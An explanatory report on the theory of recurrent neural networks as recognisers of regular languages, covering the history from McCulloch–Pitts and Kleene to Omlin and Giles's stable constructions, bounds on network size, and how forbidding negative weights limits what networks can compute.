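# Neural networks as recognisers of regular languages, and how the signs of their weights limit them

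## Finite automata, regular languages and networks that run in time steps

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network with loops. The activity of its units, or neurons, at one moment feeds into their activity at the next, so the network can read a sequence of any length one item at a time and keep a trace of the earlier items. A recurrent network that runs in separate time steps and has only finitely many distinguishable states is a finite automaton, one of the basic machines of theoretical computer science. Such networks can pick out the same sets of sequences as finite automata, and these sets are called regular languages.

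In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a logical model of networks of idealised all-or-nothing neurons, and in 1956 Stephen Kleene characterised the input sequences that bring such a network into a given state. Forcada's survey of the later literature, *Neural Networks* (2002), traces both automata theory and neural network research to the 1943 paper.

Each connection in a network has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one neuron raises the activity of another or, if the number is negative, lowers it. Much of the theory concerns what a network can no longer compute when negative numbers are not allowed. Researchers have forbidden them in three places, for unrelated reasons, and these restrictions reduce what networks can compute by different amounts.

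### Automata and regular languages

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings. A finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet, a transition function, a start state and a set of accepting states. It begins in the start state and reads a string one symbol at a time, and the transition function determines the next state from the current state and symbol. The automaton accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

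This report uses two small automata as examples throughout. The first recognises parity, the language of bit strings with an even number of ones. The second is a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that responds to the commands *set*, *reset* and *read*. It accepts a string of commands if the last command other than *read* was *set*.

| Automaton | Current state | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Parity (starts in *even*, accepts in *even*) | even | 0: even; 1: odd |
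| | odd | 0: odd; 1: even |
| Flip-flop (starts in *low*, accepts in *high*) | low | set: high; reset: low; read: low |
| | high | set: high; reset: low; read: high |

On the string 1101 the parity automaton passes from *even* through *odd*, *even* and *even* to *odd*, and rejects.

Both automata are deterministic because each combination of state and symbol has exactly one successor state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several successors or none, and it accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. It can need far fewer states than a deterministic automaton for the same language. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs four states to accept the bit strings whose third symbol from the end is a 1. When it reads a 1 in its start state, it can either stay there or move to the first of three states that count the symbols from that 1 onward. A deterministic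 automaton has to keep track of the last three bits, which takes eight states.

*Positive Neural Networks in Discrete Time Implement Monotone-Regular Behaviors* (Ameloot and Van den Bussche, 2015) describes the same machine by its parallel run, which tracks the set of states the automaton could be in after each symbol. This description suits neural networks, where several neurons can be active at once, each standing for one state. It also shows why nondeterminism adds no new languages. An automaton with m states has at most 2ᵐ sets of states, and each set and symbol determine the next set, so the sets can serve as the states of a deterministic automaton. This equivalence holds for machines that accept or reject, but *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) notes that it fails for automata that assign probabilities to strings.

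Kleene's work gave a second description of the regular languages, as those that can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation, and the star, which repeats a pattern zero or more times. Parity, for example, can be written as `0*(10*10*)*`. Many simple languages are not regular. For example, no finite automaton accepts exactly the strings that have some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, because the number of *a*'s can exceed any fixed number of states.

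### Why parity counts and the flip-flop does not

The two example automata have two states each but differ in what their symbols do to those states. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2023) treats each symbol as a function from states to states. It distinguishes permutations, which rearrange the states without merging any; resets, which send every state to the same one; and the identity, a permutation that leaves every state in place.

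In the parity automaton, the symbol 1 swaps the two states, so the state never settles during a run of ones, however long. In the flip-flop, *set* sends both states to *high*, *reset* sends both to *low*, and *read* leaves each state unchanged. A string of commands therefore leaves each state unchanged if it contains only reads, and otherwise sends both to the same state. Repeating the string has no further effect. A second swap undoes the first, whereas no command recovers the bit that a *set* has overwritten.

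An automaton counts if repeating some string from some state takes it round a cycle of two or more different states. A regular language is star-free if its minimal automaton, the deterministic one with the fewest states, does not count. The automaton must be minimal because a larger one for the same language could include a parity counter that has no effect on which strings it accepts. Star-free languages are also called aperiodic, group-free or counter-free.

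The name "star-free" comes from a different definition, which Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved equivalent in 1965: the language has an expression that uses concatenation, union, intersection and complement but no star. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) gives the example of `(01)*`, which is star-free even though it is usually written with a star. A non-empty string belongs to it if it starts with 0, ends with 1 and contains neither 00 nor 11. These conditions can be expressed without the star because "any string" is the complement of the empty set. The similar-looking `(11)*` has no such expression, because a machine that recognises it must track whether the number of ones is even. The flip-flop language is star-free, and by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 flip-flops are enough to build every star-free automaton.

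Both examples are small cases of state tracking, which *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) defines as determining a system's state from the sequence of updates applied to it. Running a program is a larger case. Suppose x, y and z start at 0, 1 and 2, and the program swaps x with y, then y with z, then x with y again. To know that x is now 2, a reader has to track which of six possible arrangements the values are in. Every swap is a permutation, so this task counts in the same sense as parity does.

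### Threshold units and their joint states

The simplest neuron in this literature is the threshold unit. At each time step it is either active (1) or silent (0). Write xⱼ(t) for the activity of neuron j at time t, uₖ(t) for the activity of input neuron k, wᵢⱼ and vᵢₖ for the weights of their connections to neuron i, and θᵢ for the threshold of neuron i. Then

xᵢ(t+1) = 1 if Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Σₖ vᵢₖ uₖ(t) ≥ θᵢ, and xᵢ(t+1) = 0 otherwise.

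A connection with a positive weight is excitatory, and one with a negative weight is inhibitory. The details of the model vary between authors. Forcada replaces the threshold with a bias, a constant added to the sum, and compares the result with zero. In McCulloch and Pitts's original model, a single active inhibitory connection stopped a neuron from firing, whatever other connections were active.

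A single threshold unit can act as a flip-flop. The unit has threshold 1, a connection to itself with weight 1, a connection from a *set* input with weight 1 and a connection from a *reset* input with weight −1. When *set* arrives, the sum is 1 or 2 and the unit becomes active. When *reset* arrives, the sum is −1 or 0 and the unit becomes inactive. A *read* input has no connection to the unit, so the sum equals the unit's previous activity and the unit keeps its state.

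The joint state of a network of n threshold units is a list of n zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible states. The update formula maps the current list and the current input to exactly one next list, which makes it the transition function of a deterministic automaton. The list at time zero is the start state, and the lists in which a chosen output unit is active are the accepting states. The network is therefore a finite automaton with at most 2ⁿ states (1,024 for ten units), and the language it recognises is regular whatever its weights are.

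The values need not be zeros and ones. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) makes the general point that if the arithmetic has a finite set of possible values, the network has finitely many state transformations and so can recognise only regular languages. For example, a network that stores d 16-bit numbers has at most 2¹⁶ᵈ states.

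This seems to contradict Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's result from the early 1990s that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can. Nowak and colleagues hold that both claims are true, but under different arithmetic. The Turing-completeness proof uses exact numbers with no limit on their digits, so a single neuron can hold an unbounded amount of information. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) reports work by Jiří Šíma in which three neurons with exact rational values are enough to give a binary network the full power of a Turing machine.

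### What it means for a network to recognise a language

An automaton reads abstract symbols, while a network receives activity on its input neurons, so a code must represent each symbol as a pattern of activity. A common choice is the one-hot code, which has one input neuron per symbol, with exactly one active at each step. A single input neuron can also receive a bit string, with silence standing for 0. Ameloot and Van den Bussche let any subset of the input neurons be active together, reasoning that a circuit in the brain receives signals from many sources in parallel. Each subset is then a separate symbol, so k input neurons give an alphabet of 2ᵏ symbols, including one for complete silence.

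In Ameloot and Van den Bussche's model, every neuron is silent at the start, but other authors choose the start state along with the weights. The network's answer is the activity of the output neuron after the last symbol. Recognition is exact, meaning that the network must give the right answer on every string of every length.

A network's correct answer may come a few steps late. A network has delay k if its output is silent for the first k symbols and from then on, after n symbols, it gives the correct answer for the first n − k of them. Any k further symbols give the network the extra steps it needs.

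Some delay is unavoidable even for parity. Suppose the output neuron is a threshold unit that should be active, with zero delay, exactly when the number of ones so far is even. Its input sum has one part from the network's old state and one from the current symbol; call the second part c₀ for the symbol 0 and c₁ for the symbol 1. After an even number of ones, a 0 must keep the sum at or above the threshold and a 1 must take it below, so c₁ must be smaller than c₀. After an odd number of ones the requirements are reversed, so c₁ must be larger than c₀. No choice of weights satisfies both, and adding neurons elsewhere in the network does not help. Forcada notes that a threshold unit can compute fourteen of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, the exceptions being exclusive or ("one or the other but not both") and its negation, and updating a parity bit is an exclusive or. One more time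 step removes the difficulty, because other neurons can first register combinations such as "even so far, and now a 1", which the output neuron can then read. The one-neuron flip-flop, by contrast, needs no delay.

Language models predict the next symbol rather than accept or reject a whole string. Sarrof and colleagues therefore use a second criterion, under which the network must output, at every step, the set of symbols that could legally come next. A network that can do this can also recognise the language, with at most one more layer to check each symbol against the preceding prediction. They therefore prove their positive results for prediction and their negative results for recognition, since these are the stronger claims in each case.

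### What weights can do and what training finds

All of these definitions concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether a training procedure would find them from examples. Forcada warns that researchers sometimes blame an architecture for what may be a fault of the training algorithm.

In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) derived weights by hand that let a two-layer linear recurrent network track the arrangements of three objects, the task in the swapping program above, over sequences of any length. They then trained networks of that type on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. They tried 27 combinations of state size, learning rate and learning-rate schedule, with three random starts each, and no network stayed above 90% accuracy at length 100 or beyond. An ordinary non-linear recurrent network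 trained on the same task succeeded at length 1,000. Training the linear network also succeeded when it started close to the hand-derived weights, and the result held on sequences at least four times longer than those in training. Some other training method might still work from a random start, but these results make lack of capacity an implausible explanation for the failures.

If an impossibility theorem shows that no weights let a network recognise a language at all string lengths, training cannot find such weights. The network may still give correct answers on every string of up to, say, fifty symbols, which could be enough for many practical purposes.

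### Three places to forbid negative numbers

Ameloot and Van den Bussche study positive networks, which are made of threshold units and have only zero or positive connection weights. They were inspired by a model of the neocortex in which excitatory connections carry most of the meaning and inhibition mainly regulates how many neurons are active. They also exclude connections from a neuron to itself because these are less common in biology, though a neuron can still influence itself through other neurons. The behaviours that such networks can recognise are called monotone-regular.

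Knorozova and Ronca restrict the weights much less. They study cascades, recurrent networks whose neurons can be ordered so that each depends only on itself, earlier neurons and the input. The new state of a neuron is α(w·x + v), where x is its old state, v is a signal computed from the input and the earlier neurons, and α is either the sign function or tanh, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. Only w, the neuron's weight on its own old state, has to be positive, while v may come from a feedforward network with weights of any sign.

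The third restriction belongs to linear recurrent networks, which several groups have developed as faster alternatives to the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. The state of a linear recurrent network is a vector or matrix of numbers H, and its update is

H(t) = A(u(t)) H(t−1) + B(u(t)),

where u(t) is the current input, A the transition matrix and B an input term. Because the old state enters only through a multiplication, hardware can process many time steps in parallel. The restriction applies to the eigenvalues of A, the numbers λ for which A multiplies some non-zero vector by exactly λ. Designers seldom impose it for its own sake. Sarrof and colleagues found in 2024 that every architecture they surveyed with an input-dependent A computed its entries through an exponential or a sigmoid function, neither of which can return a negative number.

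| Restriction | Type of network | What may not be negative | What may still be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive network | Threshold units, with loops between neurons allowed | Every connection weight, including those from input neurons | No connection weight |
| Positive self-connection | Cascade of sign or tanh neurons | The weight of each neuron onto itself, which must be above zero | Weights from the input and from earlier neurons |
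| Non-negative eigenvalues | Linear recurrent network | Every eigenvalue of the transition matrix, for every input | The input term, and single entries of a non-diagonal matrix |

The one-neuron flip-flop shows how the first two rows differ. Its self-connection is positive, with weight 1, but its connection from *reset* has weight −1, which a positive network may not contain.

The third row concerns the eigenvalues of the matrix, not its entries. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, so it has a negative eigenvalue exactly when it has a negative entry. Other matrices can have one without the other. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the two components of a vector. It has no negative entry, but it turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so −1 is one of its eigenvalues. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) has a negative entry, but its only eigenvalue is 1.

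## 1943 to 1998: turning an automaton into a network, and counting the neurons

The first networks in this literature had no negative weights, because an active inhibitory synapse prevented a neuron from firing at all instead of subtracting from the sum of its inputs. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) also assumes that a neuron needs a fixed number of active excitatory synapses to fire, that the structure of the net never changes, and that the only significant delay is at the synapse, so time can run in equal steps.

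In 1943, physiologists did not know whether inhibition vetoed a neuron's firing outright or only raised its threshold. McCulloch and Pitts proved that the choice does not affect what nets can compute, although it can affect how long they take. Raising the threshold can imitate a veto if the inhibitory neuron has enough synapses to outweigh any possible excitation. Imitating a raised threshold with vetoes requires extra neurons to check which combinations of excitation and inhibition should let the neuron fire, which takes time. Because of this equivalence, later authors could write inhibition as a negative weight.

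The 1943 paper shows that each neuron in a net without loops, or "circles", computes some combination of *and*, *or* and *and not*, applied to what the input neurons did a fixed number of steps earlier, and that every such combination can be computed by such a net. The paper's example is an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays longer. A net reproduces this if its "heat" neuron fires at time t when the heat receptor fired at t−1, or when the cold receptor fired at t−3 but not at t−2. Its "cold" neuron fires when the cold receptor fired at both t−2 and t−1. The "but not" condition requires an inhibitory synapse. A net without loops cannot compute plain negation, because every neuron needs some excitation to fire, so the net stays silent if it has received no input.

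Loops let activity circulate indefinitely, so a net's state can depend on an input from any time in the past. McCulloch and Pitts treated this case in a dense third part that few readers have managed to follow. They added that a net that can read and write on a tape can compute whatever a Turing machine can, but that without the tape it can compute only some of those things, and they did not say in usable terms which ones.

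### Kleene's theorem

Kleene (1951) answered that question in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation that he published in 1956. He wrote that he had found the 1943 treatment of loops obscure and had worked independently. According to Forcada, Kleene had also come across an apparent counterexample to one of its results, which discouraged him from deciphering the rest.

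Kleene asked which "events" a net can detect, where an event is any property of the input up to the present. He pictured the input as a table with one column per input neuron and one row per time step, counting back from now. A definite event depends only on a fixed number of recent rows. With one input neuron and three rows there are 8 possible tables, and so 2⁸ = 256 definite events. A net can detect any of them in two stages. Each first-stage neuron recognises one table, with excitatory synapses for the ones and inhibitory synapses for the zeros. An output neuron fires if any first-stage neuron did. The answer comes two steps after the last input. This counts as a delay of one in the sense defined earlier, because even the fastest neuron takes one step to respond.

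The regular events are those that one can build from definite events with three operations, which correspond to union (E or F), concatenation (F followed by E) and the star (F followed by any number of repetitions of E). One of Kleene's examples is the event that a neuron has fired an odd number of times, which is the complement of parity.

The construction follows the operations one by one. For "E or F", the two nets' output neurons are merged. For "F followed by E", the output neuron of the F net becomes an additional input to the E net, which cannot begin without it. For repetition, the output of the E net starts the E net again, which creates the loops. This feedback also causes a timing problem, because a net that needs two stages to signal an event signals a one-step event too late to catch its immediate repetition. Kleene therefore rewrote every expression so that its building blocks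 last at least two steps. The resulting net keeps the same short delay for every regular event, although for some events one inner neuron has to be firing at the start.

The converse is that every event a finite automaton can detect is regular. Kleene stated it for machines made of any finite number of cells, each with any finite number of states. His examples included neurons with synapses that become effective only after the neurons on both sides have fired together, a simple form of learning. A neuron with r such synapses has 2ʳ⁺¹ states instead of two. Since nets of simple neurons already realise all the regular events, these richer cells add no new ones. Forcada and Carrasco (2001), in *Finite-state computation in analog neural networks*, remark that computer scientists now associate regular languages with automata rather than with the nets for which Kleene defined them.

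### One neuron per state and symbol

Kleene's nets start from an expression. Marvin Minsky found a more direct way to turn an automaton into a network, and his 1967 textbook made it widely known. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) traces the method to 1954 and gives it in a modern form. For a deterministic automaton and a one-hot input code, the steps are as follows.

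1. Make one neuron for each pair (q, a) of a state and a symbol. It will be active when the automaton has just entered state q by reading a.
2. Connect the input neuron for a to every neuron (q, a), with weight 1.
3. Wherever the automaton moves from p to q on reading a, connect every neuron that stands for p to (q, a), with weight 1. It does not matter which symbol led to p.
4. Give all these neurons threshold 2, so that each needs both a suitable previous state and the right symbol.
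5. At time zero, activate one neuron that stands for the start state, with any symbol.
6. Add an output neuron with threshold 1 and a connection of weight 1 from every neuron that stands for an accepting state.

At each step exactly one state neuron and one input neuron are active, so no neuron's input sum can exceed 2. Because the automaton is deterministic, exactly one neuron reaches 2. The network for parity has four state neurons and an output.

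| Neuron | Condition for becoming active | Sources of its connections, all of weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (even, 0) | state was *even*, symbol is 0 | (even, 0), (even, 1), input 0 |
| (even, 1) | state was *odd*, symbol is 1 | (odd, 0), (odd, 1), input 1 |
| (odd, 0) | state was *odd*, symbol is 0 | (odd, 0), (odd, 1), input 0 |
| (odd, 1) | state was *even*, symbol is 1 | (even, 0), (even, 1), input 1 |
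| Output | state was *even* | (even, 0), (even, 1) |

If (even, 0) is active at the start, the string 1101 activates (odd, 1), (even, 1), (even, 0) and (odd, 1) in turn. One step later the output neuron does not fire, so the network rejects the string.

This network has no negative weights. Horne and Hush point out in *Bounds on the complexity of recurrent neural network implementations of finite state machines* that Minsky's own version uses only the weights 1 and 2. Counting modulo two therefore does not in itself require inhibition. The construction does require an input code in which exactly one symbol is active at each step, and this condition becomes important once inhibition is forbidden.

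### How many neurons an automaton needs

Minsky's network for an m-state automaton that reads bits has 2m state neurons, only one of which is active at a time. This looks wasteful, since ten neurons have 1,024 joint states. One might hope to simulate a 1,024-state automaton with ten state neurons instead of 2,048.

This works for some automata. If we extend the earlier example from the third symbol from the end to the tenth, the deterministic automaton has 1,024 states. A chain of ten threshold units recognises the same language. The first unit copies the input, each of the others copies the one before it, and the tenth gives the answer. All the weights are positive and there is no delay.

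Most automata with 1,024 states have no such network, because there are too many of them. Horne and Hush (conference paper 1993, journal version 1996) showed that there are at least (2m)ᵐ different minimal machines with m states that read and write bits. Specifying one of them therefore takes at least m log₂(2m) bits, or 11,264 bits for m = 1,024, and the network's wiring has to contain that information.

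A threshold unit with n binary inputs can compute fewer than 2^(n²) different functions, so specifying one takes at most n² bits, however finely one adjusts the weights. In a network of k neurons with a single input neuron, each unit has k + 1 inputs, so the network takes at most k(k + 1)² bits to specify, plus a few for the start state and the choice of output neuron. For 21 neurons the total is about 10,200 bits. This is less than 11,264, so some machine with 1,024 states needs at least 22 neurons.

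*Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets* (Alon, Dewdney and Ott, 1991) shows that, in the worst case, a network needs at least on the order of (m log m)^(1/3) neurons to simulate an m-state automaton. It also describes a construction with on the order of m^(3/4) neurons, which *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* credits to a 1977 paper by Dewdney. Alon and colleagues warn that both results allow neurons of arbitrary complexity, and that building one such neuron might take a complicated network of its own.

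The same counting argument gives a higher lower bound when the neurons have practical limits. If every weight comes from a fixed finite set, a network of k neurons has at most about k² connections, each described by a constant number of bits. Then k² must be at least of the order of m log m, so k must be at least of the order of √(m log m). If each neuron may have only a fixed number of incoming connections, its fan-in, then identifying the source of each connection takes about log k bits, and the whole wiring takes about k log k. This total must also be at least of the order of m log m, so k must grow at least in proportion to m. With a small fan-in, therefore, no construction that works for every automaton can improve on Minsky's by more than a constant factor.

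### Storing the state in binary

Horne and Hush reduced the number of neurons by separating the memory from the logic. They numbered the m states and stored the current state's number in binary, which takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ neurons. The rest of the network computes the transition function. For 1,024 states, this function has eleven input bits (ten for the old state and one for the symbol) and eleven output bits (ten for the new state and one for the answer).

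Minsky's network in effect has one neuron for each line of the transition table, and a table for 1,024 states and two symbols has 2,048 lines. A layered network can use fewer neurons by sharing them between lines. Horne and Hush used a theorem O. B. Lupanov published in 1973, whose proof they call extremely complex. The theorem implies that a function with n input bits and n output bits needs only on the order of √(2ⁿ) threshold units. Since 2ⁿ is proportional to the number of states, m, the whole network needs on the order of √m neurons.

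They also proved that √m is the best possible if the network stores its state in ⌈log₂ m⌉ neurons. Each neuron then has to respond to only about 2m combinations of state and input. This leaves fewer distinct functions for a neuron to compute, so specifying the function of a neuron with k inputs takes about k log m bits instead of k². A network of k neurons therefore takes about k² log m bits to specify. Since specifying an m-state automaton takes about m log m bits, k must be at least of the order of √m.

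These networks have several layers, and the signal passes through all of them before the next symbol arrives. If each neuron takes a full time step, as in McCulloch and Pitts's model, the symbols have to arrive more slowly. Comparing these networks with Minsky's by neuron count alone leaves out this slowdown.

Piotr Indyk reached the same order of growth in 1995 with a code that represents each state by four active neurons, where Dewdney had used two. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes his construction as a refinement of Dewdney's. Such codes are compact. For example, two groups of 32 neurons, with one active in each, can distinguish 32² = 1,024 states. Other neurons detect which states could have led to a given part of the new code, and the input symbol selects among them. For larger alphabets, the network's size grows in proportion to both the number of symbols and √m.

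Recent summaries, including *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, call Indyk's √m optimal without stating conditions, but older papers do state them. *Neural Language Acceptors* (Šíma and Wiedermann, 1995) reports that Indyk's lower bound holds for networks whose weights grow at most polynomially with the number of neurons. *Analog Stable Simulation of Discrete Neural Networks* (Šíma, 1997) gives a second sufficient condition, a delay of at most order log m. Without such a condition, the counting argument guarantees a lower bound of only (m log m)^(1/3). Horne and Hush left open whether a code with more than ⌈log₂ m⌉ state neurons could do better than theirs.

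| Conditions | Growth of the lower bound | Growth of the upper bound | Value of these terms for m = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any weights, any fan-in (Alon and colleagues) | (m log m)^(1/3) | m^(3/4) | 22 and 181 |
| Indyk; the lower bound assumes polynomial weights or a delay of at most order log m | √m | √m | 32 |
| State in ⌈log₂ m⌉ neurons, any weights (Horne and Hush) | √m | √m | 32 |
| Same code, all weights and thresholds −1 or 1 (Horne and Hush) | √(m log m) | √(m log m) | 101 |
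| Same code, fan-in of two (Horne and Hush) | m | m | 1,024 |

The bounds hold only up to a constant factor, which the notation omits and which may be large, so the numbers in the last column are not neuron counts. If the factor in front of √m were 64, the compressed network for 1,024 states would be exactly as large as Minsky's. The bounds do show how network size grows with m. Four times as many states require four times as many neurons in Minsky's network, but only about twice as many in Indyk's.

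Horne and Hush also show that restricting the weights to −1 and 1 increases the network's order of growth by a factor of √(log m). This factor is only eight for a machine with 18 × 10¹⁸ states. Without the restriction, some threshold functions of n inputs need whole-number weights as large as 2ⁿ, which would be awkward to store in hardware. The result concerns the size of the weights and doesn't cover networks without inhibition, because −1 is still allowed.

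The reductions in neuron count disappear when a network has to output probabilities. Svete and Cotterell studied networks of threshold units that assign a probability to each possible next symbol, as a language model does. Each state of a probabilistic automaton can have its own distribution over next symbols, unrelated to the others. The network computes its distribution from a weighted sum of its neurons' activities, and with fewer neurons than states it cannot produce all these distributions independently. Simulating an arbitrary deterministic automaton with m states therefore takes a number of neurons proportional to m, and in general to m times the number of symbols, which is the size of Minsky's network. Particular families of automata can need far fewer. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* gives the example of correctly nested brackets of limited depth, where a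 network can be exponentially smaller than the automaton.

### From a regular expression to a network

The number of states can overstate how complicated a language is. The automaton for "the tenth symbol from the end is a 1" has 1,024 states, but a regular expression for it needs only a few dozen characters. Šíma and Wiedermann therefore measured network size against the length of the expression. They called their networks neural acceptors in 1995 and neuromata in the journal version, *Theory of neuromata* (1998).

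Their construction uses one neuron for each 0 or 1 written in the expression, plus an input neuron, a start neuron and an output neuron. A connection runs from one symbol's neuron to another's wherever the second symbol can directly follow the first in a string that matches the expression. The start neuron is active only at time zero and excites the neurons for symbols that can come first. The output neuron fires if the neuron for any symbol that can come last was active one step before.

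A single input neuron carries the string and stays silent for 0, so the symbol neurons for 0 and for 1 need different weights. Suppose a neuron has d incoming connections of weight 1 from the start neuron and other symbol neurons.

- A neuron for the symbol 1 has a connection of weight d from the input neuron and threshold d + 1. It fires only if the input is active and at least one of the other d sources was active.
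- A neuron for the symbol 0 has a connection of weight −d from the input neuron and threshold 1. It fires only if the input is silent and at least one of the other sources was active.

This gives five symbol neurons and eight neurons in all for the parity expression `0*(10*10*)*`. On the string 110, activity passes from the start neuron to the first 1, the second 1 and the last 0, and then the output neuron fires. On 1101, activity moves on from the last 0 to the first 1, which cannot end a string in the language, so the output neuron does not fire. With other expressions, several symbol neurons may be active at once, because the network follows every possible reading of the string in parallel. The only negative weights run from the input neuron to the neurons for 0, because this code represents a 0 by the absence of activity.

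The number of neurons is proportional to the length n of the expression, and Šíma and Wiedermann proved that in general it cannot grow more slowly than that. For each n they defined a language with an expression of length proportional to n, and a set of 2ⁿ − 1 prefixes. For any two of these prefixes, some continuation turns one into a string in the language but not the other. The network must therefore be in a different joint state after each prefix, and it needs about n neurons to have that many states.

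Smaller networks can recognise some particular expressions. To recognise one fixed string of n bits, Šíma and Wiedermann needed only on the order of √n neurons. For a string of 10,000 bits, the network collects the input in a buffer of 100 neurons. Each of 100 comparison neurons stores one block of 100 bits in the signs of its weights, +1 for a one and −1 for a zero, and clock neurons activate the comparisons in order. The network has about 500 neurons and, because each comparison neuron is connected to the whole buffer, more than 10,000 connections. A second version also has only on the order of √n connections, but it packs each block into a single weight that can be as large as 2^√n. Describing either network takes a number of bits proportional to n, because the first has more connections and the second has larger weights.

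*Theory of neuromata* proves that a constant delay gives a network no essential advantage, because the delay can be cut to a single step while the number of bits in the network's description grows at most polynomially. Šíma's 1997 paper extended the size results to smooth neurons, which can imitate a network of threshold units with one smooth neuron per unit.

### When the weights must be symmetric

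Weights can be restricted by symmetry as well as by sign. In a Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, the connection from neuron i to neuron j has the same weight as the one from j to i, so two neurons can excite or inhibit each other, but only equally. Šíma and Wiedermann applied this rule to all connections except those from the input neuron, and called the languages that such networks recognise Hopfield languages.

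In a network with symmetric weights, if the input repeats every two steps, the joint state eventually does too, and from then on it no longer depends on how many repetitions there have been. This leads to the criterion that a regular language is a Hopfield language if and only if, for all strings v and w and every two-symbol string x, the strings v xⁿ w (with n copies of x) are either all in the language or all outside it from some n onward.

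Parity fails this test because each additional copy of 01 adds a single 1 to the string, so membership keeps alternating. Other languages that fail are `(1010)*`, which allows only even numbers of copies of 10, and `(000)*`, which allows only lengths that are multiples of three.

The language `(11)*` does pass, even though it is not star-free. Adding two ones never changes whether the length is even, and a string that contains a zero is not in the language anyway. A symmetric network can track even and odd time steps with two neurons that excite each other and are active on alternate steps. Input patterns with longer periods can also prevent a symmetric network from settling. For example, `(001001)*` passes the test, although an automaton for it has to distinguish even from odd numbers of copies of 001.

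Every star-free language meets the condition, because once a string x of any length has been repeated enough times, further copies do not affect membership. The Hopfield languages therefore lie strictly between the star-free and the regular languages. Like the star-free languages, they are closed under union, intersection, complement and concatenation, but not under the star. For example, the language containing only the string 1010 is a Hopfield language, but `(1010)*` is not. Hopfield languages can still be recognised with a number of neurons proportional to the length of the expression, so symmetry does not increase the order of growth.

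## The 1990s: smooth neurons, noise and keeping states apart

A designer can wire threshold units by hand, but gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, cannot adjust them. Gradient descent works out how the network's error responds to a slight change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. A slight change to a threshold unit's weights usually has no effect at all, because the sum stays on the same side of the threshold. Researchers who wanted networks to learn automata from example strings therefore replaced the step with a smooth curve, most often the logistic function

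g(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

which rises from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ at x = 0. Siegelmann (1996) mentions a second motive, the biological plausibility of continuous signals.

A smooth neuron's output never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the network has infinitely many possible states and need not behave like a finite automaton. Around 1990 several groups found that trained networks gave right answers on strings about as long as those in training and wrong answers on longer ones. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, explain that the values that stand for different states form separate clusters at first, but the clusters blur as the string goes on and finally merge. Researchers call this instability. Some avoided it by extracting an automaton from the trained network, but this did not show how to choose finite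 weights that keep the states apart on strings of every length.

### Omlin and Giles's construction

Christian Omlin and Lee Giles gave a recipe in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, published in the Journal of the ACM in 1996. They used a second-order network, in which each weight multiplies the product of one state neuron's activity and one input neuron's activity:

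xᵢ(t+1) = g( Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ xⱼ(t) uₖ(t) + bᵢ ).

With a one-hot input code, only the weights for the current symbol matter, so the input in effect selects a matrix. This can also happen in a linear recurrent network, but here the network applies the curve g after the multiplication. The network has one neuron per state of the automaton and one output neuron. A single positive number H sets all the weights.

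1. If the automaton moves from state j to state i on symbol k, the weight Wᵢⱼₖ is +H.
2. If symbol k takes the automaton out of state j, the weight Wⱼⱼₖ from neuron j to itself is −H.
3. All other weights between state neurons are zero.
4. The output neuron has weight +H for every combination of state and symbol that leads to an accepting state, and −H for every other combination.
5. Every bias is −H/2, which keeps a neuron low unless something excites it.

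When the parity automaton with H = 6 is in *even*, the *even* neuron has value 1 and the *odd* neuron 0. If the next symbol is 1, the *odd* neuron receives 6 − 3 = 3 and rises to 0.953. The negative weight gives the *even* neuron an input of −6 − 3 = −9, so it falls to 0.0001, switching the old state off.

The bias would have made the *even* neuron low without the negative weight. The neuron would have received −3 and fallen to 0.047. The patent *Fault-tolerant implementation of finite-state automata in recurrent neural networks* supports this. To protect each neuron against k − 1 weights stuck at zero, a designer needs k copies of every +H weight but no extra copies of the −H weights.

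### Why H must exceed 4

The difficulty arises over many steps. Suppose the parity network reads a long run of zeros, which should not change its state. At each step the high neuron replaces its value x with g(Hx − H/2).

| Zeros read | High neuron, H = 3 | High neuron, H = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.722 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.933 |
| 5 | 0.588 | 0.930 |
| 10 | 0.521 | 0.929 |

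The low neuron's value is one minus the high neuron's, so with H = 3 it has risen to 0.479 after ten zeros, and the two states have almost merged. With H = 6 the values settle at 0.929 and 0.071.

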